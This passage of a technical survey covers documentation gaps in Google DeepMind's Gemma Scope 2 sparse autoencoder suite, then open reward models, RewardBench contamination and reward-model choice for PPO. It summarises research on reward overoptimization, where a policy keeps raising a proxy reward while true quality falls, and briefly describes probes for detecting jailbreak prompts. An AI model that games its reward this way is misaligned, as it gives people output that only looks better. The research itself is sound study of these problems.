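Nobody has measured $r$ for interpretability papers, and 0.5 is only an illustration. The true value would be close to zero for mistakes in a team's own prompts or statistics, and high for a conclusion that depends on which latents the SAE contains. Ten papers that each used a different layer of Gemma Scope would be less dependent on one another than ten that used the same layer, although all the SAEs in the suite share a starting seed, recipe and source of text.

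A shared SAE makes it much easier to find out why two studies disagree. Anyone who doubts that latent 6510 misses "short" can load the same weights and check. If each team had trained its own SAE, a disagreement could come from the training or the analysis, and finding the cause could take longer than either study. Kantamneni and colleagues had this difficulty with Anthropic's result. They suggested a single unusual dataset or a weak baseline as possible explanations, but could not check the first because they did not have the dataset.

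This is a good reason to begin with a shared download, but it does not make ten papers on that download stronger evidence about the model. Even one extra SAE from a separate training run strengthens that evidence a lot. The few SAEs that Chanin and colleagues trained on Qwen and Llama probably did more to show that absorption is a general problem than another hundred from Gemma Scope would have.

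## Gemma Scope 2: what the documentation of a released suite states and omits

Google DeepMind released its second suite, Gemma Scope 2, in December 2025, and included some SAEs that differ only in their seed. The suite is for Gemma 3, a newer family of open-weight models in five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, each with a base and an instruction-tuned version. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe the training in a technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2*.

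The suite has transcoders and SAEs for every layer of all ten models, at the same three sites as in the first suite, with about 16,000 or 262,000 latents. Four layers of each model have a wider selection, including residual-stream SAEs with about a million latents. The first suite covered only three layers of the largest Gemma 2 model, so the new one most helps people who want to trace a computation through a 27B model.

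Some of the new artifacts span several layers. A crosscoder reconstructs the residual stream at four layers together, so one latent can represent a feature that persists across layers. A cross-layer transcoder, released only for the 270M and 1B models, predicts the outputs of all a model's MLPs from their inputs.

The extra seeds cover one combination of width and L0 at the four selected layers, but the paper doesn't specify which combination or how many seeds. Users can measure how well separate runs agree at that setting, but not how agreement changes with width. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared seeds of TopK transcoders for one layer of Gemma 3 4B. As width increased, the share of latents with a strong match under another seed fell from about 30% (9,800 of about 32,000) to about 2% (22,000 of about a million). In the smallest transcoders,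 more than three quarters of the matched latents closely followed a single neuron of the MLP, which may be why they reappeared.

### Why the team released more SAEs

Earlier in 2025, the same team had announced that it was giving fundamental SAE research a lower priority. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained the decision with an experiment on detecting harmful intent in prompts to the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on harmful and harmless requests, some with jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get around a model's refusals. They then tested the probes on other datasets, on jailbreaks left out of training, and on harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

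A linear probe on the raw activations was almost perfect, with an AUC above 0.999 even on the unfamiliar prompts. No single SAE latent could fit the training data, but probes using about 20 latents could. Those probes also worked on new prompts of the same kind but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Finetuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions scored 0.0018 lower than the raw-activation probe on familiar test prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones, so the SAE was probably discarding information that the probe needed.

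The SAEs did help the team find a fault in its data. One of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed differences like this before comparing the methods, which also helped the linear probe. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this made the comparison a little unfair to SAEs. They also came to doubt that even a perfect SAE should win such a test, since harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts.

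They did not think this experiment alone justified changing direction. They also relied on negative results from other projects, including Kantamneni and colleagues' comparison of SAEs with plain probes, and on how few clear successes anyone had found. If SAEs were a big step forward, they argued, it should not be so hard to find tasks where SAEs beat simpler methods. They still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour in a model.

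There is still a reasonable case for publishing another suite. The team was pessimistic about improving SAEs, but outsiders who wanted to use them still had to pay to train them. In its announcement, Google DeepMind mentions the lower priority of SAE work and hopes that the suite will be useful to the community.

Later work supports both the pessimism and the remaining use. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at ICML 2026, tests four SAE designs on artificial data with known features and reports that three recovered only 7–9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance. In *Position*, presented at the same conference, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that SAEs are more effective for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. The question-mark latent fits this view well, because nobody had been looking for it.

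### Retraining from the paper

Few people could retrain the whole suite, but a university group might want to retrain one SAE to test a finding. McDougall and colleagues describe only what differs from the first suite, so the group would need both papers.

| What a retrainer needs | What the Gemma Scope 2 paper gives |
|---|---|
| Optimizer, learning rate, batch size, bandwidth, starting values | Exact values |
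| Sparsity warm-up | 50,000 steps, where the first suite used 10,000 |
| L0 penalty | A formula without the coefficient |
| Penalty on frequent latents | A description in words |
| Matryoshka loss | A mention, without the formula or group sizes |
| Text for base-model SAEs | The same distribution as Gemma 3's pretraining text |
| Text for instruction-tuned SAEs | Two public sets of user prompts, with answers that Gemma generated |
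| Tokens per SAE | No figure |

The chat data is an improvement on the first suite's training data for its instruction-tuned models' SAEs, which was ordinary text formatted as user prompts. Smith and colleagues compared training new SAEs on chat data with finetuning existing ones and found little difference on their probing task. Gemma Scope 2 uses finetuning. Because the prompts and the Gemma models are public, outsiders could generate similar chat data, even though they can't get the pretraining text.

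The missing token count is harder to fill in, because McDougall and colleagues may have lengthened only the warm-up or the training runs as well. The paper covers only changes, so the omission could mean that the first suite's 4, 8 and 16 billion tokens still apply. But the new warm-up uses about 205 million tokens, which would be 5% of a 4-billion-token run, up from about 1% in the first suite.

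The new L0 penalty aims at a target sparsity $L_0^\star$ instead of simply rewarding fewer active latents:

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^\star}\,\big(\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_0 - L_0^\star\big)^2.$$

The formula is for one activation $\mathbf{x}$, so it doesn't specify whether training applies the penalty to each token or to the average number of active latents over a batch. Suppose the target is 50, and two tokens have 30 and 70 active latents. Their average is 50, so a penalty on the average is zero. Applied to each token, the penalty is $0.04\lambda \times 400 = 16\lambda$. The per-token version would push the SAE toward the same number of latents on every token, much like TopK. McDougall and colleagues say they want to target the *expected* sparsity, which suggests the average, but anyone retraining the SAE would have to guess.

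The scale is also uncertain. McDougall and colleagues chose the factor $2/L_0^\star$ so that the gradient would roughly match that of the old linear penalty when L0 is twice the target. The gradient of the printed formula with respect to L0 is

$$4\lambda\,\frac{\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_0 - L_0^\star}{L_0^\star},$$

which is $4\lambda$ at twice the target, compared with $\lambda$ for the linear penalty. A factor of $1/(2L_0^\star)$ would give an exact match there. Someone who tunes $\lambda$ from scratch can ignore this, but anyone who carries over a value from an SAE with the linear penalty could be wrong by a factor of four.

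An L0 penalty doesn't distinguish between many rare latents and a few very common ones. Twenty latents that each fire on 1% of tokens add 0.2 to the average L0, and so does one latent that fires on 20%. Smith and colleagues found that latents which fire very often are frequently hard to interpret, and tested a penalty to prevent them. If $p_i$ is the share of tokens on which latent $i$ fires, their penalty is proportional to

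$$\sum_i \left(p_i + \frac{p_i^2}{p_0}\right),$$

where $p_0$ sets the frequency above which the squared term dominates. With $p_0 = 0.1$, the twenty rare latents cost 0.22 and the common one costs 0.6.

McDougall and colleagues kept the quadratic L0 penalty and added a separate penalty for frequent latents. They report that an aggressive version of the added penalty eliminated every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens, but they don't give its formula or strength. They cite the team's 2024 paper on Gated SAEs for the method. The experiments of Smith and colleagues are a much closer match, and a reader who followed only the citation could miss them.

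The technical paper mentions the Matryoshka loss, the remedy for absorption, only in passing. Google DeepMind's announcement says that the team used "a version of" it. Without the group sizes, someone retraining the SAEs can't reproduce the loss, and users can't tell which latents belong to the smallest dictionary, where the broadest concepts should be. *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs*, the post for the much smaller MATS release, gives the group boundaries and says the first group should contain the most frequent concepts. In Gemma Scope 2, lower-numbered latents do tend to fire more often, so users can start looking for the broadest concepts there.

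McDougall and colleagues also finetuned a few SAEs and transcoders end to end, with a loss that includes the effect of the reconstruction on the model's predictions. They give the formula for this loss, but not the weight given to that effect or a list of the SAEs and transcoders they finetuned.

### Conflicting accounts of the multi-layer models

Anyone retraining the crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders would have to decide which of several statements to follow. In the introduction, McDougall and colleagues say they reduced the computation needed by using sparse kernels, code that skips calculations for inactive latents. In an appendix, they describe using these kernels in experiments with BatchTopK SAEs, then say the final release has only JumpReLU SAEs and that extending the kernels to JumpReLU brought no benefit at their scale.

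Later in the same appendix, the team writes that it typically trains multi-layer SAEs and transcoders with BatchTopK, to use sparse kernels, and then converts them to JumpReLU. This could explain how a release containing only JumpReLU models also benefited from the kernels. But according to the announcement, the team trained all the models with a quadratic L0 penalty. BatchTopK normally has no such penalty, since it fixes sparsity directly.

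The paper is dated 16 September 2025, three months before the release, so some passages may describe plans that later changed. Anyone retraining these models should look for a newer version of the paper and contact the team if the conflict remains.

Each SAE's configuration file is another place to check for training settings. The landing page of Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* also links to a notebook on training JumpReLU SAEs in JAX and PyTorch. The first suite's page advertises a tutorial in the same words, including the "(NEW!)" label, so this is probably the older notebook. If so, it would cover the basic method but not the second suite's penalties. The configuration files matter more because even a correct tutorial can't show which settings produced a particular SAE.

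Some clear instructions in the paper are still easy to miss. During training, the SAEs subtracted the decoder bias from each activation before encoding it. McDougall and colleagues later folded this step into the encoder bias:

$$W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}} = W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \big(\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}} - W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}\big).$$

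The published encoder bias is the whole expression in brackets, so users should give the SAE the unmodified activation. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) used the suite to measure how finetuning changes Gemma 3 1B, but its encoder formula still includes the subtraction. If the code follows that formula, it subtracts the bias twice and shifts every latent relative to its threshold. After finetuning on a reasoning dataset, the raw activations at layer 22 had a cosine similarity of 0.960 to the originals, while the SAE latents had 0.557. The second figure depends on which latents cross their thresholds, so a shift could affect it. Chopra may have used the SAEs correctly and only written the formula wrongly, which readers can check because the code is public.

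### The model card for 4B

In August 2026, the card for the instruction-tuned 4B model in Google's *Gemma Scope 2* repository contained simpler mistakes. It correctly introduced the files as trained on Gemma 3 4B IT, but further down it described the main folder of residual-stream SAEs as trained on the 270M base model. The sample code specified a layer 12 SAE from that folder, which, according to the technical paper, holds SAEs only for layers 9, 17, 22 and 29.

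Layer 12 is one of the four selected layers for the 270M model, so both mistakes probably came from copying the 270M card. The 4B card also describes a folder of cross-layer transcoders, although the suite has none for 4B. The announcement attributes its example latents to the 27B model, but later also mistakenly attributes them to the 270M model. Some of the latents are from layer 53, and the 270M model has far fewer layers than that.

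The sample code should at least fail with an error, and a user can find layer 12 in another folder that covers every layer. The wrong model name could do more harm, because a reader might conclude that the 4B folder contains misplaced 270M files or cite the wrong model in a paper. Users could avoid the first mistake by checking the vector length, since the two models have activations of different sizes.

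The card is more helpful on choosing an SAE. Google recommends 64,000 or 256,000 latents and a medium L0 for most tasks, and refers users to the configuration file for the exact L0. Users need the file for this because "medium" covers a target range from 30 to 60. The card defines "large" as 60 to 150, while the announcement starts it at 90.

Neuronpedia usually displays some of an SAE's configuration beside its latents, but for a layer 17 SAE on Gemma 3 4B it shows "No Configuration Found". Its page for an SAE from the first suite, *GEMMA-2-9B · 9-GEMMASCOPE-RES-16K*, lists a context size of 1,024 and a public version of the Pile as the dataset. Lieberum and colleagues trained that suite on text like Gemma 1's pretraining data, so the Pile is probably what Neuronpedia used to collect examples of each latent firing. Someone who took "Dataset" to mean training data would be worse off than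 if the field were empty, because they would retrain the SAE on the wrong text.

### How this compares with other model cards

According to *MetaGAI* (2026), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 and wanted them to cover evaluation, use and limits. Hugging Face's template covers more, and *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) counts 39 elements in it, including training data, training procedure and hyperparameters. Conferences such as NeurIPS also ask authors to complete a checklist that covers their experimental settings, how they chose them, and the computing resources they used.

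Most publishers fall well short of this. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined Hugging Face as it stood in October 2022. Only 32,111 of 74,970 model repositories had a model card, although those received 90.5% of the downloads. The researchers used keywords to identify each card's sections.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
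| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Training sections did not always contain much information useful for retraining. Of these sections, 39.5% discussed hyperparameters and 32.7% discussed training data, or about 29% and 24% of all cards.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) found similar rates among about 98,000 models, with hyperparameters for 25.4% and technical limitations for 16.7%. It found datasets for 39.4%, while a study of 159,000 models cited in *When Models Meet Users* (2026) found that only 14% disclosed training datasets. The figure evidently depends on what counts as disclosure. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reported much better documentation, with evaluation metrics in over 90% of cards, but it examined only 100 cards.

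The 4B model card has no section on hyperparameters, evaluation or limitations, and on its own it is typical of Hugging Face. The technical paper adds exact optimizer settings, evaluation results and an account of some things that didn't work, which makes Gemma Scope 2 far better documented than most models there.

Counting sections also can't detect the 4B card's mistakes. A keyword search would find the name of a training model and count it as present, even though it is the wrong model. Copying between cards is common. *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (2024) describes some collected cards as "minimally modified copies of existing ones". *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* (2025) cites a related finding that cards within a model family tend to become shorter and more standardized. A suite with ten repositories is especially prone to this because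 writing ten cards by hand is tedious.

### A minimum record for an SAE suite

A record much shorter than a technical paper could still be useful, as long as it included the details that users and retrainers have had to guess.

| Part | What to record | A question it would have answered |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Model revision, layer, site, width, seed, every loss term with its coefficient, number formats, software versions, and any rescaling or folding after training | Did the multi-layer models in Gemma Scope 2 train with BatchTopK? |
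| Data | Dataset and revision, token count, sequence length, shuffling, excluded tokens | Did the SAE ever train on a start token? |
| Metrics | L0, missed variance and delta loss, with the text and tokens used to measure them | Why does an SAE labelled 68 have 105 active latents on a prompt? |
| Failed settings | Values and methods tried and dropped, with what went wrong | Did Llama Scope's team see gradient projection add noise, or only suspect it? |
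| Known defects | A dated list on the card, with the affected files | Which version of the Pile did pythia-2.8b-deduped train on? |

Small projects already publish some of this. A table in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) gives the learning rate and number formats for its SAEs, along with a batch size of 4,096, 12,207 updates and 49,999,872 tokens. Readers can check these last three figures, because the batch size times the number of updates equals the token count. The table also lists SAELens version 6.51.1, but the same appendix lists version 6.24.6 for the software environment and does not state whether the work used both.

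The card for *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b*, which uses a different method to split activations into components, includes a machine-readable record. The record lists the exact dataset revision, the million tokens used for fitting and the sampling seed of 0. It also has a field, set to "false", for whether the fitting samples included the start token. A similar field in the first Gemma Scope would have given users an early clue about the spike on the start token.

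The training program can write the configuration and data parts to separate files for each SAE, and a script can build the cards from those files. A 4B card made this way would be unlikely to name the 270M model. Evaluation code can add the metrics.

People have to write the other two parts, which contain more of what a team learned by doing the work. McDougall and colleagues give a good example of a failed setting, one that another team could spend weeks rediscovering. When they started a multi-layer model by joining latents from single-layer SAEs, they got several latents for nearly the same concept, so they went through the layers in order and skipped later latents that were too similar to ones already chosen.

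Liang and colleagues added model cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. A Hugging Face employee spent about 40 minutes on each card, describing models that other people had trained. Someone outside the training team can collect public facts in that time but cannot list the runs the team abandoned.

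## Open reward models as common reference points

An SAE is useful only to people who study the model whose activations it learned to reconstruct. A reward model takes ordinary text, so anyone can use it to score any language model's responses. If two teams measure their gains with the same public reward model, readers can compare their numbers directly. Teams also train policies against public reward models, but the case for a shared one is weaker for that purpose.

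### From preference pairs to scores

Developers usually take a finished language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it on many pairs of responses that annotators have compared. Let $r(x, y)$ be the score for response $y$ to prompt $x$. The Bradley-Terry model, from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons, turns the scores of the chosen response $y_c$ and the rejected response $y_r$ into a probability:

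$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The loss for the pair is $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability the model gives to the annotator's choice. If the chosen response scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4, the gap is 0.8, $P$ is about 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. If the annotator had preferred the other response, the loss would be 1.17. Training pushes the two scores apart in proportion to $1 - P$, which is 0.31 here. At a gap of 4 it is only about 0.02, so pairs that the model already gets right by a wide margin change it very little.

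The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes this training procedure as logistic regression on score differences and warns against treating a raw score as an absolute measure of quality. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that the arbitrary constant added to the scores can even differ from prompt to prompt. This is a problem when taking the median or minimum score of several reward models, since one of them may score everything higher. Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with it by adding a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

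### Choices behind a download

Someone who downloads a reward model gets a number for each response and few clues about where it came from. The Chinese company Skywork AI described its choices unusually well when it released two reward models together with their preference data (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024, *Skywork-Reward*). While building a benchmark, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025, *RewardBench 2*) trained 120 reward models with various settings, and their results give an idea of how much such choices matter. All scores below are out of 100.

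| Choice | Skywork-Reward | Effect of varying it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct or Gemma 2 27B IT | On the same data, the best score was 64.9 from Llama 3.1 8B Base and 73.3 from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct |
| Data and annotators | Seven public datasets with labels from people, GPT-4 and another reward model | Replacing a GPT-4o-labelled mix with Skywork's lowered factuality from 75.4 to 62.5 and raised focus on the question from 76.2 to 92.3 |
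| Filtering | About 378,000 pairs cut to 82,000 | The smaller set raised RewardBench scores from 91.8 to 92.5 (8B) and from 92.6 to 93.8 (27B) |
| Epochs (passes through the data) | Two | One, two and three epochs gave 60.0, 63.5 and 61.9 at a low learning rate, and 55.6, 52.9 and 49.8 at a higher one |

Only two of Skywork's seven datasets have human labels. Four come from Magpie, a method for generating both user queries and answers with a language model. Those four supply about 73% of the final pairs, and an older reward model, ArmoRM, chose the better and worse answer in each pair. A researcher who uses Skywork-Reward to stand in for human preferences is therefore relying heavily on what it learned from ArmoRM's labels.

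Liu and colleagues also adjusted ArmoRM's scores by hand because it often rated answers from an 8B model above those from 70B models, which they took to be a bias. They subtracted 0.1 from the scores for the 8B model's data and 0.05 from those for one of the 70B datasets so that the order matched their expectations, but they didn't search for the best offsets. After this adjustment and the other filters, only 42 pairs from the 8B model remained.

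For safety, they kept only the adversarial pairs that an earlier version of their reward model classified correctly, because adding all of them had hurt general performance more than it helped safety. Nobody could work this out from the weights. The published pairs reflect these decisions, so others can retrain on them without making the decisions again.

Users also need to know whether anyone has shifted or rescaled the scores. Adding a constant to every score or multiplying every score by a positive number does not change which of two responses scores higher, but it can change which responses exceed a fixed cutoff.

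### Training signal, selector and judge

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy to score higher. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the initial policy:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x, y)] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}}).$$

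The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the output probabilities of the policy $\pi$ have changed. Doubling every reward score would halve the relative weight of the KL penalty.

A reward model can also be used to select responses without any further training. In best-of-N sampling, the policy generates N responses to a prompt and the user keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

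Researchers sometimes treat the scores of a large "gold" reward model as the truth. They can then generate hundreds of thousands of judgments that would be far too expensive to collect from people.

### Overoptimization

The best-known experiment with a gold judge comes from OpenAI. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens as a policy scores higher and higher on an imperfect reward model. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the gold judge to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels and kept the rest for validation.

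They then optimized a policy against each proxy, by best-of-N or by PPO, and scored the results with the gold judge. The gold score at first rose and later fell, even as the proxy score went on rising. They call this overoptimization. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these formulas fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

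The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the proxy. For best-of-N, the gold judge's score peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak is at $d = 2.5$, or a KL divergence of 6.25. The divergence for best-of-N is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, so this corresponds to about 1,400 samples per prompt. Taking more samples would raise the proxy's score for the chosen response but lower the gold judge's score.

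Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples. It still held when they extended the test to 60,000, which is much stronger evidence than a good fit to data they had already seen. Larger proxy reward models and more preference data gave better gold scores and less overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization but overoptimized about as much, though they tried only two policy sizes.

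The setup treats the gold judge as right by definition, so it leaves out the errors that can arise when people prefer a response that merely looks good. A proxy may also resemble another reward model more than human judgment. Outsiders could not rerun the study to check how much this mattered, because OpenAI had not released the GPT-3 models or the gold judge.

### The same design with public models

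Four years later, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) at MIT ran a similar study, *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, using only models that anyone can download. The gold judge was a 70B reward model from Nvidia's Nemotron family. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and another Qwen3 model wrote the responses to prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations.

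Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of preference data, so the MIT team concentrated on that. In a simplified mathematical model, where the quality of responses follows a normal distribution, they proved that the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed. With few comparisons, letting the policy move further soon stops helping. With many comparisons, a tight limit on the policy wastes some of what they could teach it.

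To test the dependence on $M$, they trained ten 0.6B proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons each. They generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached with any N. A curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variance between proxies, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. Preference data therefore has steeply diminishing returns, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

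The exact form of the scaling law is uncertain. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and it fit very slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the 0.6B proxies when the labels were noisy. For the larger proxies, with noise-free labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit better. Aouad and colleagues didn't train any policies by reinforcement learning, and they leave a test with human preferences to future work. Other groups can now fill both gaps more easily, because they can keep the same judge and change only the part they doubt.

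### Skywork-Reward and the overlap with RewardBench

RewardBench, which Nathan Lambert and colleagues released in March 2024, became the standard public test for reward models. It has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response, and measures how often a reward model gives the better response the higher score. In October 2024, Skywork's 27B model ranked first on the RewardBench leaderboard and its 8B model ranked seventh.

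While Liu and colleagues were writing their paper, the RewardBench team told them that about 5,000 prompts in their training data might overlap with the benchmark. The prompts came from a Magpie dataset generated by Llama 3.1 405B Instruct. The RewardBench team suspected that Llama had been trained on the benchmark's prompts and reproduced them. If so, test material reached Skywork's data through another company's model, without anyone deliberately copying it.

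The leaderboard's maintainers supplied a script for finding overlaps. Skywork used it to remove the matching Magpie pairs, released the remaining data as version 0.2, and retrained both models.

| | Original (v0.1) | Corrected (v0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Training prompts flagged as overlapping | 5,402 | 445 |
| RewardBench prompts with a match in the data | 673 | 460 |
| RewardBench score, 8B | 92.5 | 93.1 |
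| RewardBench score, 27B | 93.8 | 94.3 |

Both scores rose, although removing leaked test material should normally lower a score. Liu and colleagues guess that many of the removed pairs expressed preferences that conflicted with the benchmark's. The change could also be noise, since they report one retrained model of each size and the gains are only about half a point. They write that scores rose in every category except Chat, which is true of the 8B model, but the 27B model gained slightly on Chat and lost 1.5 points on Chat Hard, which has trickier pairs.

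In later results on RewardBench 2, which has mostly new prompts, the original models instead score higher than the corrected ones. Malik and colleagues report 75.8 for the original 27B model and 75.3 for the corrected one. The original 8B model scores 73.1 in their table, and the corrected one scores 71.8 in a later Skywork paper. The correction made the RewardBench scores easier to interpret, but there is no good evidence that it made the reward models better or worse.

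Skywork gave the corrected models new names and kept the old ones available, so Malik's team could still test both 27B versions in 2025. Even the corrected data contains matches for 460 RewardBench prompts. Liu and colleagues found more overlap in a popular mix of 700,000 pairs that other leading reward models had trained on, which had 15,349 flagged prompts.

They also chose not to release some models that scored higher. Further filtering and some more Magpie data brought the 27B model to 96.8 on RewardBench. They said it was unclear whether the improvement came from a better reward signal or from overfitting to the benchmark, and they wanted to test the models in RLHF before releasing them.

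### Skywork-Reward-V2

This caution was reasonable, because RewardBench was becoming less useful as a guide. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* that, among the top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with *worse* performance after RLHF.

Skywork's own researchers were just as critical. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) compared 31 open reward models on RewardBench and seven newer benchmarks. An increase from about 80 to over 90 on RewardBench did not reliably improve scores on the other benchmarks. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. The team calls this stagnation and dates it to September 2024, when its own first models began to spread.

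The team responded with much more data, gathering 40 million preference pairs from public sources. It trained eight new reward models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 26 million of those pairs. In the first stage of selection, people checked a small set of pairs, and language models labelled similar ones using the human labels as examples. The team trained a reward model on the result, looked for pairs like the ones the model got wrong, and repeated the process eight times. In the second stage, the team extended the selection to tens of millions of pairs without further human work.

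The smallest new model's results show how misleading RewardBench alone had become. The model scored 85.2 on RewardBench, well below the 94.3 of the corrected 27B model from 2024, yet across seven benchmarks, including RewardBench, it averaged 70.9 and the older model 71.2. Skywork ran these evaluations itself, but Malik and colleagues also list one of the new 8B models first on RewardBench 2, with 84.1.

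### RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues, mostly at the Allen Institute for AI, built the second version around prompts that reward models were unlikely to have seen. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users. The team checked them for overlap with 20 common language model tests, so that a good score would not just reflect familiarity with those tests.

For most prompts the reward model has to pick one correct response out of four, so guessing gives 25% instead of 50%. The six categories test whether it can:

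- detect factual errors;
- check a precise instruction, such as answering without the letter "u";
- recognise correct mathematics;
- judge when a response should refuse;
- prefer a response that stays on the question;
- treat equally good answers alike.

The last category has prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well there if it scores every correct colour above every wrong one without strongly favouring red over green.

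Scores are about 20 points lower than on RewardBench. For instance, the score of Skywork's corrected 27B model fell from 94.3 to 75.3. Some of the drop comes from the format, which requires a model to beat three wrong responses. If a model won each comparison 94.3% of the time, independently, it would beat all three $0.943^3$, or about 84%, of the time. The remaining nine points or so must come from harder material.

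The more useful result is that these scores predict how well a reward model picks the best of several responses. The team had Tulu 3 8B SFT, one of the Allen Institute's own models, write 16 responses to each of many prompts from seven standard tests, then used each of 113 reward models to pick the best ones. The average quality of a model's picks correlated at 0.87 with its RewardBench 2 score. The benchmark is therefore a good guide for choosing a selector, at least when the candidates' scores differ widely, but it is less reliable for small differences. One reward model with a benchmark score of 60.0 reached 53.6 as a selector, while another with 66.7 reached only 50.0.

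The team deliberately used a fairly weak policy. Stronger policies got more of their 16 responses right, so there were fewer wrong ones for the reward models to screen out. The correlation may therefore be lower for someone sampling from a stronger policy.

### Matching the reward model to the policy

Benchmark scores predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO against 17 of their reward models and averaged the results over nine tests. Before PPO, the policy scored 54.1. The five reward models below were all trained for one epoch at the same learning rate.

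| Base of the reward model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | As a selector | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

The reward model with the best benchmark score was also the best selector, but training the policy against it hardly helped. Reward models that started from the policy itself worked much better for training, even with lower benchmark scores. The nine reasonable ones built on Tulu, with data that matched the PPO prompts, all brought the policy to between 59.5 and 60.7, although their benchmark scores ranged from about 50 to 69.

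Random variation is unlikely to explain the gap. The full results include two pairs of reward models with identical listed recipes, and the policies trained against them differed by 0.8 points in one pair and 1.3 in the other. Changing the base model lowered scores by three to six points. Training the reward model only on Skywork's data, whose prompts differed from those used in PPO, had a smaller effect.

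Tulu and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both started from Llama 3.1 8B Base and differ only in their later training. If even that difference matters, a reward model from an unrelated family could be a worse match. The team didn't test any in PPO because a reward model with a different tokenizer is awkward to combine with the policy.

All 17 runs trained the same policy, so they don't establish that the policy and reward model must match. Llama-based reward models might work badly in PPO with any policy. Training a Llama policy against both kinds of reward model would distinguish between these explanations. The KL penalty might also matter, because the same penalty is relatively weaker for a reward model whose scores are more spread out. The team repeated the poor runs with a penalty of 0.0325 instead of 0.05 and saw the same gap, but didn't investigate further.

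Some support for matching comes from a study by Noam Razin and colleagues, which Malik and colleagues cite. It found that training depends on the reward model's accuracy and also on how much its scores vary across the policy's own responses. If nearly all of those responses get the same score, the policy has little to learn from. That variation depends on both models, so the same published reward model could work well for training one policy and poorly for another.

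Publishing the weights helps less with a reward model used for PPO training than it does with an SAE. Malik's team advises people who train with PPO to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to their own policy, instead of downloading the checkpoint. To do this, they would need the preference data and the training settings, and would have to do the training run that the download was supposed to save them.

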